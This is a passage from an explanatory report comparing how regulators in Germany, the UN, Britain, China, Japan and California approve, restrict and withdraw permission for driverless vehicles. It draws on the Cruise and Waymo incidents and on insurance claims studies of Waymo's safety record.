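Permission to test can widen in stages, as it did for the supplier ZF. The KBA first let ZF test automated vehicles only on specific routes or in urban areas. ZF later received a permit for level 4 tests across Germany, according to EVMagz. The permit excludes motorways and any road with a speed limit above 100 km/h (62 mph), and it runs until the end of 2026, with a possible extension to 2028. ZF began its tests in North Rhine-Westphalia with Rheinbahn, a local transit operator. The permit covers only testing, so it doesn't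 mean the KBA has found the system ready for ordinary service.

The Turkish company Karsan announced in 2025 that it was the first bus manufacturer to receive level 4 approval from the KBA. *Karsan receives level 4 autonomous approval in Germany* (Willetts, 2025) reports that its electric bus may operate "on a planned route without a driver in the cab". Outsiders can often learn a permit's conditions from company announcements like this one, but they rarely see the test results that persuaded the authority.

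Few companies have used the German rules commercially. Mercedes-Benz and BMW both won approval for level 3 systems, then announced in early 2026 that they would drop them because of high costs and low demand. The parliamentary researchers found that neither level 3 nor level 4 vehicles had reached German roads in significant numbers. Studies and companies mostly attributed this to the lack of common international rules, which made it hard to sell the same vehicle outside Germany.

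### The United Nations regulation isn't in force yet

The regulation that the UN's vehicle forum adopted in June 2026 is meant to supply those common rules, but no authority can grant an approval under it until it enters into force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of draft Regulation No. 185 on July 30, and the draft will count as adopted after six months unless more than one-fifth of them object. An official who works on the rules expects them to enter into force in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

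The forum put nearly the same requirements into two legal instruments. Countries that apply the regulation, such as the EU members and Japan, will recognize one another's approvals. The global technical regulation is for a wider group that includes the United States and China, but Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes it as a template that each country may or may not adopt. In January, NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the draft, partly to learn how it might relate to future American rules.

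Both versions require the manufacturer to have a safety management system and write a safety case. UN News reports that the management system must cover the ADS's full life cycle and be audited. The authority or an appointed assessor reviews the safety case, checks whether the company has considered all reasonably foreseeable situations, and draws on track tests, road tests and simulation. After launch, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report significant safety events.

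The drafts rely more on these documents and on monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" (session records, GlobalAutoRegs). This lets the same regulation cover a slow shuttle and a motorway truck, but it leaves much more to each authority's judgment, so two authorities could disagree about the same safety case. The forum is preparing a guide to help authorities interpret the rules consistently.

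The regulation's safety standard is also more demanding than the EU's definition of unreasonable risk. An automated driving system must perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Suppose careful drivers have half as many injury crashes as the average driver. A car with 40% fewer than average would be safer than ordinary traffic but would not meet the standard.

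### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain put almost the same phrase into law in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The Act requires ministers to write a Statement of Safety Principles intended to make authorized vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and British roads safer overall than they would be without those vehicles. A company must take legal responsibility for how each authorized vehicle drives, and it commits a crime if it gives the government false safety information or withholds required information.

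The Act doesn't define how careful a driver must be to count as careful. Ministers could use a model of an attentive driver, as Waymo does in simulation, or require a crash rate that is below the average by some margin. The choice could decide whether a particular car passes. The government began asking for evidence on the principles in June 2025, when it planned to have the whole Act working in the second half of 2027.

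In June 2025 the UK government said it would bring forward permits for small driverless taxi and bus pilots to spring 2026. Before granting one, it must consult the traffic authorities and emergency services that the pilot is likely to affect substantially. It must also consider how much the pilot would improve understanding of older and disabled passengers' needs. A taxi-like service needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London, whereas San Francisco had no such veto over Waymo.

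These permits mainly exempt a pilot service from laws written for taxis and buses with drivers. They resemble the CPUC's passenger permits more than the DMV's safety review. The company must separately make sure its vehicle is legal to use on the road. Under the government's non-binding code of practice for trials, companies should write a safety case and publish a shortened version.

### China removes the driver one seat at a time

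In China, national ministries set the framework and cities issue most of the permits. Under national trial rules from 2021, a company first tests on a closed course, where an outside laboratory examines the car's automated functions. It can then test on public roads with a safety driver. To carry passengers or goods on a trial basis, it must complete at least 240 hours or 1,000 kilometers of road testing in the intended area, without a traffic violation or a crash for which its car was responsible.

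A thousand kilometers is 621 miles, about one-eightieth of what California requires in each testing stage. By the rule of three, driving that distance without a crash puts the upper bound on the crash rate at about 4,800 per million miles, compared with 60 for California's minimum distance.

Cities add more steps before a car may run empty. In Beijing, the safety operator moved from the driver's seat to the front passenger seat, then to the back seat, and finally out of the car. Baidu and Pony.ai received permits for the passenger-seat stage in April 2022, and by March 2023 both could run cars in part of the city with nobody aboard. An operator in the passenger seat can still stop the car but is slower to correct its steering, so each move lets officials see more realistically how the car drives without help. The risk to other road users also increases gradually.

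The transport ministry's guidelines of December 2023 let fully automated taxis operate with remote safety staff if the city government agrees. They require at least one remote staff member for every three cars. This ratio makes a stalled car less likely to wait for help, but makes a large fleet expensive.

Chinese officials have tightened the rules quickly after a serious crash, even one that didn't involve a driverless car. On March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway and three people died. A driver-assistance system had been controlling the car until seconds before the impact. At a meeting the next month, the industry ministry told carmakers to stop advertising such systems as "autonomous driving" and to test updates thoroughly and get approval before sending them to customers' cars. California eased its proposed rules for updates a few months later, when the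 DMV dropped its plan to make companies submit a revised safety case after every material change.

China is also writing national requirements for automated driving. Its representative told the UN forum in January 2026 that the Chinese rules build on the draft global regulation and add more detailed provisions.

### A golf cart in Japan

Japan has allowed level 4 services since April 2023, and the first one shows how an approval works from application to suspension. The service uses a seven-seat electric cart in Eiheiji, a temple town in Fukui Prefecture. The cart follows a guide wire along about 2 kilometers of a former railway line, now a path for pedestrians and cyclists.

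The service needed approval from two bodies. The transport ministry examined the vehicle together with the conditions in which it would drive itself, and approved it in March 2023. The cart could go no faster than 12 km/h (7 mph) and could not run automatically at night or in heavy rain, snow or thick fog. The operator then gave the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the police, a plan covering the route, the hours, the staff and what they would do after a crash. The commission must ask the local mayor's opinion and consider whether a service will benefit residents. It granted the permit in May, and the cart began carrying passengers with one remote supervisor for up to three vehicles.

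On October 29, 2023, a cart brushed against a bicycle parked beside the path. Nobody was hurt, but the service stopped. Investigators found that the camera software did not recognize the bicycle because it had been trained on too few images of bicycles without riders. The developers retrained the software, and the service resumed on March 16, 2024.

A bump at walking pace stopped the service for four and a half months. That was practical for a few carts in a small town, but a fleet the size of Waymo's would have many minor contacts every month and couldn't stop for each one. Still, the pause made the operator find and fix the cause before carrying more passengers, which a limit on crash rates alone would not have required.

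### Who sees the evidence itself?

The EU authority has to inspect some of the evidence behind a company's safety case and see the vehicle perform, whereas the California DMV reads the company's description of its safety case and can ask for the evidence.

| System | What officials receive | Who examines the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| California | Description of the safety case; test mileage and incident data | No required government test |
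| European Union | Formal documentation, with access to the confidential analysis | The authority or its technical service |
| UN regulation, expected in 2027 | Safety case and audit of safety management | The authority or its technical service |
| Britain's pilot permits | Plans for the passenger service | No driving test under the permit itself |
| China's trial permits | Laboratory report and road-test record | An outside laboratory |
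| Japan | Technical application and operating plan | The transport ministry |

The EU's approach would be more likely to catch the hypothetical company that tested its taxi's reactions only 60 times, always on a dry track. Even if the company's description left out both facts, an inspector who opened the test records would see them and could ask for a test on wet pavement.

The EU also requires its assessors to be competent in the main safety standards for car electronics and automated functions, while California only allows the DMV to consult such experts. But in the EU, manufacturers usually pay the technical services that test their vehicles and can often choose among them, which gives the services a reason to be lenient.

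California requires far more road experience than the EU, which sets no minimum mileage. California also receives mileage and incident reports every month, instead of every year as in the EU. The monthly reports could reveal a problem that inspectors missed before launch. Europe has too few driverless vehicles for crash rates to show whether its closer inspection has made them safer than Waymo's cars.

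Mutual recognition also limits who sees the evidence. In January 2026, Switzerland asked the UN forum whether the rules on an authority's expertise would bind countries that accept another country's approval. Britain's representative answered that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval. An official in a country that accepts a foreign approval may therefore know less about a vehicle's safety case than California's DMV does.

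## What evidence led regulators to withdraw permission?

Even a careful inspection before launch will miss some faults, so a regulator also has to decide when to withdraw permission. California has withdrawn permission from both companies it had allowed to charge for driverless rides. In October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless cars after one of them dragged an injured woman along a street. In November 2026 it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because they kept entering construction zones, although Waymo reported no injuries.

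### The Cruise collision

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise braked but ran her over. It stopped, then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries. The human driver fled.

Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise, traced the second movement to the car's software, which had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. Cruise had programmed the car to pull over after that kind of collision. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have realized there had been an accident and would not have driven on without checking.

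Many drivers might also have hit the woman, since another car had thrown her into the lane. But driving on with her underneath was a failure of Cruise's software, and any car running that software could have done the same. Crash statistics don't show this difference, because they count the whole event as one injury crash, the same as a bump that leaves someone with a sore neck.

In September 2023, Cruise published a comparison in which its cars had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers over their first million driverless miles. That is far too few miles to measure serious injuries, and no collision rate could have shown what a car would do with a person trapped under it.

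### What Cruise told officials

Cruise's staff met city, state and federal officials the next day. According to the DMV's suspension order, they showed the department a video that ended when the car first stopped, and said nothing about the second movement. The DMV heard about that movement from another agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on October 13. Cruise maintained that it had shown the DMV the full video.

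The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before those meetings. It found that staff had tried to play the full video for officials, but internet problems had probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly or completely. The staff did not describe the dragging aloud. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive anyone, and blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators.

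Cruise paid for this review, which is a reason to treat its finding about intent with caution. Cruise's written crash report to NHTSA also left out the dragging, which a bad connection can't explain.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on October 24. One of its reasons was that the cars "are not safe for public operation", as Hawkins (2023) reported in *California DMV suspends Cruise’s robotaxi permit ‘effective immediately’*. Another was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The suspension covered paid service and driverless testing, but Cruise could still test with a driver in the seat.

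Since the DMV gave both reasons, it is unclear whether the dragging alone would have led to a suspension. Within weeks, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision, but it had no comparable fix for its failure to disclose the dragging. The DMV depends on companies for nearly everything it knows about their cars, including crash reports and safety cases, so a company that leaves out the worst part of a crash casts doubt on the rest of its evidence.

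The later penalties were all for failures of disclosure. Cruise agreed to pay the CPUC $112,500 and NHTSA $1.5 million. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine. These penalties totaled about $2.1 million, which was tiny compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise. The safety engineer Philip Koopman similarly says of traffic tickets, in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, that a fine of several hundred dollars "doesn't mean much to a big company".

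Losing permission harmed Cruise much more. It stopped driverless operation nationwide two days after the suspension, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November 2023. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise had resumed carrying paying passengers in driverless cars.

### The power to restrict part of a service

In August 2023, a week after the CPUC let Cruise charge for rides throughout San Francisco, one of its cars collided with a fire truck. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet during the investigation, and Cruise agreed. The DMV's rules at the time provided for suspending or revoking a permit, but not for limiting one in this way.

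California DMV's April 2026 deployment rules gave the department the power to cut the number of cars, the hours or the operational design domain (ODD), for example by excluding a type of road or bad weather. It can also make the company put a test driver or support staff back in the cars. Unlike a full suspension, which stops every car the permit covers, a partial restriction lets the company keep running the rest of its service.

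The DMV must normally give 30 days' notice of either measure, but it can act immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard" or if the company has misrepresented safety information. Cruise's incomplete account would therefore be enough for an immediate suspension today, even if the DMV found no fault with how its cars drove.

A company has five days after an immediate order to ask for a hearing, and the DMV must hold one within 21 days. The order stays in force in the meantime. The DMV's director or one of its employees runs the hearing, so the department reviews its own order.

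To get a restriction lifted, the company submits data on how it has dealt with the problem. The DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied, but the rules don't set a number of miles or a failure rate that would satisfy it.

### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. By June 2026 it had found at least 13 cases of its cars driving into freeway sections closed for construction, six in Phoenix in April and seven in San Francisco in May, according to American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026). The software sometimes failed to detect the closure signs and sometimes prioritized avoiding a different hazard.

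Waymo paused freeway rides in May and filed a recall of 3,871 vehicles in June (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) notes that driving at speed through a construction zone makes a collision more likely. On June 16 Waymo began updating the software to recognize these zones and avoid entering them, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a summary of the recall record. Waymo resumed freeway rides later that year.

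The cars then had more closed-lane incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. On November 5, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame.

The next day, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, and it drove briefly onto the shoulder. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer had to swerve in front of it to make it slow down. A video of the encounter spread widely.

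On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways. The order applies to its permits for deployment and driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the DMV as saying the cars had entered the Burlingame closure "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions". Waymo could continue on city streets, and it is still testing on freeways with trained staff at the wheel.

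### What counts as an "imminent hazard"

Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. But an imminent hazard doesn't require either under the California DMV's rules, which define it as an operating condition with a "substantial likelihood" that a severe injury may occur, or become worse, before anyone can finish investigating the risk.

Whether the freeway incidents met this definition depends on how likely each one was to severely injure someone. Waymo's cars had 11 incidents in 40 days, a rate that would produce about 50 during a six-month investigation. If each had a 2% chance of causing a severe injury, the chance of at least one severe injury in that time would be about 64%. If each had a 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 5%, which is hard to call substantial.

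The 11 incidents without a severe injury are too few to show which figure is closer, because they are consistent with a risk as high as 24% per incident. The DMV has not published an estimate either. It said it withdrew permission because people and equipment were present in the closures, so it relied on the obvious danger of a car driving at speed among road workers.

Waymo also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter. That is hard to accept, because at least 24 are known and the last 11 happened after a software update meant to prevent them.

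### Changes since the order

Waymo also stopped carrying freeway passengers in its other markets, where the California DMV has no authority. On November 19 it filed two recalls, each appearing to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. It has removed freeway driving until it finds a permanent solution for the closed lanes. Rivers reported on November 30 that Waymo was still working on one.

The other recall concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished updating the software by November 6, before it filed the recall.

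A DMV spokesperson told the Associated Press that the freeway restriction will last until Waymo shows it has taken "effective corrective actions" (*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The DMV has not said when it will decide, and nobody had reported a change by December 5.

### The San Francisco power outage

Waymo had an equally visible failure in December 2025 and kept its permits. A fire at an electrical substation on December 20 cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go. So many cars sent requests at once that the assistants couldn't keep up, and cars waited in the street.

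Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 intersections where the traffic signals were out that day. But some of the stalled cars blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended its service that evening. It resumed the next day and promised software that would account for large outages.

When hundreds of cars requested help at once at traffic lights that were out, the team of assistants they shared could not keep up. Testing a single car would not have revealed this problem, because one request causes little trouble.

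### Recalls for faults in the software

Waymo can recall its cars without bringing them to a garage, because it owns them and can update their software remotely. It often updates the software before it files the recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), for example, dates from May but concerns software that Waymo had replaced the previous November. Such a recall puts a fault on the public record but doesn't take the cars off the road.

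| Recall filed | Vehicles | What the cars could do |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Misjudge the path of a vehicle under tow |
| June 2024 | 672 | Hit a utility pole |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit chains, gates and similar barriers |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Set off again while a school bus was still loading or unloading |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Drive into standing water |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Enter a closed freeway construction zone |
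| November 2026 | 4,488 | Enter a closed freeway lane |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Respond wrongly to a person directing traffic |

Waymo's February 2024 recall followed two crashes in Phoenix in which its cars made the same mistake. They hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other because both misjudged which way it would move behind its tow truck.

The flood recall shows how fast a company can respond to a single event. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo encountered a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo changed its operations the same day. NHTSA (2026) described the defect as software that could make a car slow down but still drive into the water.

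The school bus problem has lasted much longer. Drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars would stop and then drive on before the bus had turned off its lights or folded in its stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, asked Waymo to stay off the road while school buses were running, and Waymo declined.

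Waymo said it had updated every affected car by November 2025. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update (Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026)). The inquiry could lead to another recall, but it doesn't stop the cars from running.

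California's DMV can now immediately suspend vehicles covered by a recall of their driving system while that recall is open. The November recall over closed lanes appears to cover Waymo's whole fleet and has no permanent fix yet, so the DMV may have grounds to stop every Waymo in the state, but it has left them on city streets. The rule gives the DMV a useful backstop, but it could also make a company slower to admit a defect that it can't fix quickly.

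### Do repeated failures outweigh a good average?

The freeway order seems to show that a few well-publicized mistakes can outweigh a very good safety record, but other cases fit that pattern less well. In an earlier case in the table, the DMV suspended the driverless testing permit of Pony.ai, a Chinese company, after one of its cars hit a road divider in Fremont.

| Event | Injuries | Repeated after a claimed fix? | Effect on permission |
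|---|---|---|---|
| Pony.ai car hits a divider, 2021 | None | No | Driverless testing suspended |
| Cruise car drags a pedestrian, 2023 | One, severe | No | All driverless operation suspended |
| Waymos stall in a power outage, 2025 | None reported | No | None |
| Waymo hits a child in Santa Monica, 2026 | One, minor | No | None; federal investigations |
| Waymos pass stopped school buses, 2025–26 | None reported | Yes | None; federal inquiry |
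| Waymos enter closed freeway lanes, 2026 | None reported | Yes | Barred from California freeways |

Pony.ai and Cruise each lost permission after one crash, so regulators didn't need to see repeated incidents. Publicity and injuries didn't always lead them to withdraw permission. Waymo kept its permits after pictures of its stalled cars spread around the world following the power outage, and after one of its cars hit the child, who, the company said, had run out from behind a tall parked vehicle.

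In both the Cruise and freeway cases, the DMV had reason to doubt what the company had told it, either about the crash or about the repair. A failed repair is especially damaging because the company has already had a chance to find the cause. But Waymo has kept its permission to operate even though its school bus violations also continued after a repair. Many of those violations were in Texas, which had no permit to withdraw until May 2026. The response may therefore depend as much on who has the power to act as on the evidence, though six cases are too few to establish a rule.

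Regulators have a good argument for acting on repeated failures even when the average safety record is excellent. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so it can't show that the cars are safe there, and a fatal crash in a freeway construction zone wouldn't change its results. Even if it included freeways, one more serious crash would lower the reduction in serious-injury crashes only from 95% to about 93%.

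An average also doesn't show who bears the risk. Road workers spend whole shifts beside traffic and gain nothing from safer left turns downtown. When three cars enter the same closure, they have probably made the same mistake for the same reason, and more cars could make it at the next closure. A regulator that waited for the crash rate to rise would act only after workers had been hurt.

Suspending a driverless service that is safer than human drivers can also lead to injuries, though these are less visible. Waymo drives about 2.6 million miles a week in California, roughly half of them with a rider. If human drivers replaced only the miles with a rider, they would have about five injury crashes a week at the rate Waymo uses as its benchmark. Waymo has fewer than two a week over all its miles, including the empty ones. By this rough estimate, suspending the whole service would cause about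 three extra injury crashes a week, or fewer if many riders took a bus or stayed at home.

Human drivers enter construction zones too, and about 900 people a year die in work-zone crashes in the United States. Nobody records how often people drive into closed lanes without hitting anything, so the DMV couldn't have known whether Waymo's cars did so more often per mile than human drivers. People are also more likely to film a driverless car's mistakes, which makes them seem more common than similar mistakes by human drivers.

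These objections are strong against a full suspension but much weaker against the freeway order. The DMV let Waymo keep driving on city streets, where its safety record is well established, and removed it from freeways, where it had published no comparable record and its repair had failed. The order may still make some trips more dangerous, because riders may switch to human drivers or take a Waymo through city streets, where crashes are generally more common per mile than on freeways.

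That cost grows the longer the restriction lasts, so the DMV should say what would end it. For example, it could ask Waymo to show that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 of the closures they meet. By the rule of three, the cars would have to meet about 3,000 closures without entering any. Waymo could collect much of this evidence now with its test drivers on the freeway, as long as it counted every time a driver had to steer the car away from a closure.

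## What did insurers accept?

When the California DMV barred Waymo from freeways, it had to issue an order and face questions about it. An insurer that turns down a driverless fleet, or charges it double, doesn't have to explain its decision to the public. The DMV judges whether a car poses an unreasonable risk, while an insurer estimates what the risk will cost and whether the customer will pay that price, so an insurer can accept a fairly dangerous car if the premium is high enough.

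### How an underwriter sets a price

An underwriter decides whether an insurer will cover a risk, and on what terms. To set the price, the underwriter first multiplies the expected number of claims (the frequency) by their average cost (the severity). If a fleet has 2 claims per million miles and each costs $20,000, the expected cost is $40,000 per million miles, or 4 cents a mile. The underwriter then adds the insurer's expenses and profit, and a margin in case the estimate is wrong.

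That margin can be small for human drivers, because insurers have decades of claims to work from. They have very few claims for a new kind of driver, so an underwriter can start from the figures for human drivers and raise the price. The insurer can also cap what it pays, leave the first part of each loss to the customer, exclude some causes of loss, or decline to offer cover.

Some of the earliest cover for Waymo was for small, familiar losses rather than the hardest ones to insure, such as a claim for killing a pedestrian. *Riders in Waymo's self-driving cars will now be insured* (Hawkins, 2017) reported that Waymo would cover its riders for things like lost property and medical costs from a trip. The cover would come through a startup called Trov, with an affiliate of the reinsurer Munich Re taking the risk.

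Actuaries, who do the mathematics of insurance, have a standard way to use a short record. They average the customer's own claim rate with the rate of a larger group, and give the customer's record a weight of

*Z* = *w*/(*w* + *K*)

where *w* is the exposure, here the miles driven. *K* is large if each record is erratic, and small if the members of the group really do differ from one another. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applied the method to 648 crashes that Waymo reported to NHTSA between June 2025 and April 2026.

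| City | Miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles | Weight on the city's own record | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 39% | 6.14 |
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 46% | 4.37 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 32% | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 12% | 6.12 |

These weights imply a *K* of about 56 million miles, so a city's own record counts for half of its rate only after Waymo has driven that far there. With a million miles, the city's record would get a weight of less than 2%. Austin's reported crash rate was 3.5 times that of Phoenix, but its blended rate is only 1.4 times as high. Austin's reported rate is probably too high, because Jang divided the recent miles among the cities according to their shares of Waymo's all-time miles, which understates the recent miles in a city where the service is new.

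Jang also estimated rates for cities with no record, using a model that gives more weight to data from places with similar streets. For Miami, the 95% range is 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, a roughly 250-fold difference. One million miles of driving there would change the central estimate substantially, to 0.30 after no crashes or 2.13 after three.

The central estimates look too low. They are 0.68 for Miami, 0.98 for Denver and 1.18 for Boston, while the lowest rate in the four existing cities was 2.90. In the model, much of the crash rate comes from the software version involved in most of the crashes, and the forecasts appear to leave that effect out. An insurer that priced a Miami policy from the central estimate would probably lose money.

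Software updates also cause problems for the standard method, which assumes that the risk stays the same while the record builds up. Jang's model treats each major version as a somewhat different risk. This is sensible, but it divides an already short record into smaller pieces.

Federal crash reports are also a poor substitute for claims. The crashes Jang studied come to 5.6 per million miles, but over an earlier 25.3 million miles Waymo had about 0.4 liability claims per million. Many reported crashes are trivial, or someone else pays for them. Safer cars make the shortage of claims data worse. When Waymo (2022) began working with the reinsurer Swiss Re, it expected "fewer claims data to feed existing insurance underwriting and actuarial models".

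### Does California's $5 million say anything about safety?

California law requires a company to prove that it can pay $5 million in damages before it tests automated cars, and again before it deploys them. The California DMV's deployment rules require this proof in addition to the insurance any vehicle owner must have. According to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026), 38 states have rules on liability cover for automated vehicles, with minimums from $750,000 in Arkansas to $5 million in California.

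The $5 million the law requires doesn't grow with the fleet. Waymo's 2018 application to test driverless cars covered 39 minivans, and by October 2026 the company had roughly 4,000 cars nationwide. A single severe injury can cost more than $5 million. Cruise reportedly paid between $8 million and $12 million to the woman its car dragged along a San Francisco street.

Companies can meet the requirement with an insurance policy, a surety bond or self-insurance, and these provide very different evidence about safety. Self-insurance shows only that a company can pay claims. Alphabet could afford the claims of a fleet that crashed ten times as often as human drivers. A bond shows little more, because the company must repay any claim the surety pays. The surety therefore mainly needs to know whether the company is solvent.

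An insurance policy could be better evidence, because an insurer that underestimates a car's risk loses its own money. But to judge what a policy shows about safety, an outsider would need to know the premium, the limit and how much of each loss the car company pays itself. If Waymo paid the first $4 million of every claim, for example, its insurer would have little reason to care how often the cars had minor crashes.

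Miller (2018), in *Waymo's Driverless Application Is Scrubbed of Insurance Details*, reported that the DMV had blacked out the names of Waymo's insurers and the amounts of cover in the public version of the company's testing application. Consumer Watchdog said Waymo had claimed these details as trade secrets, and that the public version showed only that the company had general and automobile liability policies. John Simpson, who worked for the group, told Miller that "policy limits and information about coverage should be available to the public".

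The requirement gives the DMV no evidence of how often the cars crash, but it still protects people, because a victim who wins in court is more likely to collect the money. It also gives a company a reason to avoid crashes that it will have to pay for.

### Waymo's first claims study

Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, had claims data that could provide better evidence on that question than proof of insurance. Three of its researchers and three from Waymo compared the two companies' records in *Comparative Safety Performance of Autonomous- and Human Drivers* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2023). They counted third-party liability claims, which are demands for payment from people who say the insured car injured them or damaged their property.

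The study counted a claim only if it had led to a payment or probably would. It therefore measures harm for which the driver was at least partly responsible. If someone runs into the back of a stationary Waymo, the collision normally counts in the crash statistics but not in this study.

The figures for human drivers came from more than 600,000 claims across 125 billion miles of driving between 2016 and 2021. The researchers kept only cars registered in the zip codes where Waymo operated in San Francisco and the Phoenix area, then weighted the two places by how much Waymo drove in each.

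The weakest step was estimating how far people had driven, because an insurer usually knows how many years it has covered a car but not its mileage. If 10,000 cars produce 130 injury claims in a year and each car drives 12,000 miles, the rate is 1.08 claims per million miles. If each drives only 9,000 miles, the rate is 1.44, and the same drivers look a third more dangerous. The researchers estimated mileage from state traffic counts and vehicle registrations. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) points out that such estimates may be inaccurate.

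The researchers also had city mileage estimates, but they used the statewide ones, which assume more miles per car and so make human drivers look safer. The claims against human drivers also included freeway driving, which Waymo mostly didn't do at the time. Freeways usually have fewer crashes per mile, so this probably favored the human drivers too.

The table gives claims per million miles from 2018 to August 2023, with the matching human rate in brackets.

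| Who was driving Waymo's cars | Miles (millions) | Injury claims | Property claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trained person, with the software off | 14.4 | 0.55 (1.01) | 2.22 (3.34) |
| The software, with a trained person watching | 35.2 | 0.09 (1.09) | 0.17 (3.17) |
| The software alone | 3.9 | 0 (1.11) | 0.78 (3.26) |

Waymo's cars had no injury claims in 3.87 million miles. The 95% confidence interval for their claim rate extends up to 0.95 per million miles, only just below the human drivers' rate of 1.11. This supports a much more modest conclusion than Waymo's announcement that its technology had "completely eliminated" injury claims.

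Waymo's own trained drivers are a harder test. At their rate, the driverless cars would have had about 2 injury claims. They had none, but a fleet that averages 2 has none about 12% of the time, so the result could easily be luck. The property result is stronger, because the cars had 3 claims when the trained drivers' rate would have produced 8 or 9. Chance would produce a count that low only about 3% of the time, though this rough comparison ignores the different mix of cities.

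Property claims were rarest when the software drove and a trained person supervised. An insurer can't assume that a good record under supervision will continue without it.

### Nine claims instead of 78

The next study, *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* by Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, covered 25.3 million driverless miles and added Los Angeles and Austin. It used a similar method, but this time four of the six researchers worked for Waymo. The human baseline drew on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles, according to Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024). Over 25.3 million miles, human drivers would have had 78 property claims and 26 injury claims, while Waymo had nine property claims and two injury claims.

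For counts this small, the exact 95% interval comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen at random and at a steady average rate. The upper limit is 7.2 because a fleet that averaged 7.2 injury claims over this distance would have two or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is 0.24 because a fleet that averaged 0.24 would have two or more only 2.5% of the time.

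| Type of claim | Expected of human drivers | Waymo's claims | 95% interval for Waymo's average | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 78 | 9 | 4.1 to 17.1 | 88% | 78% to 95% |
| Injury | 26 | 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 | 92% | 72% to 99% |

Even at the least favorable end of each interval, the improvement is large. Errors in the mileage estimates can't explain it, since the difference in property claims would disappear only if people drove almost nine times as far as the researchers assumed.

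The study also compared Waymo with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, many of which brake automatically or warn of a collision. Waymo had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims than these drivers. Because Waymo had only two injury claims, the reduction in injury claims could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 99%.

Both injury claims were still open when the study came out. If Waymo pays neither, its count of paid injury claims would be zero and the lower end of the interval would rise to about 86%. More claims could also arrive, since an injured person in California generally has two years to sue. If two more people made successful claims, the reduction would be 85%, with an interval of about 61% to 96%. Di Lillo and colleagues argued in the first study that unexpected late claims are less likely for Waymo, because its cars detect collisions that a human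 driver might not report.

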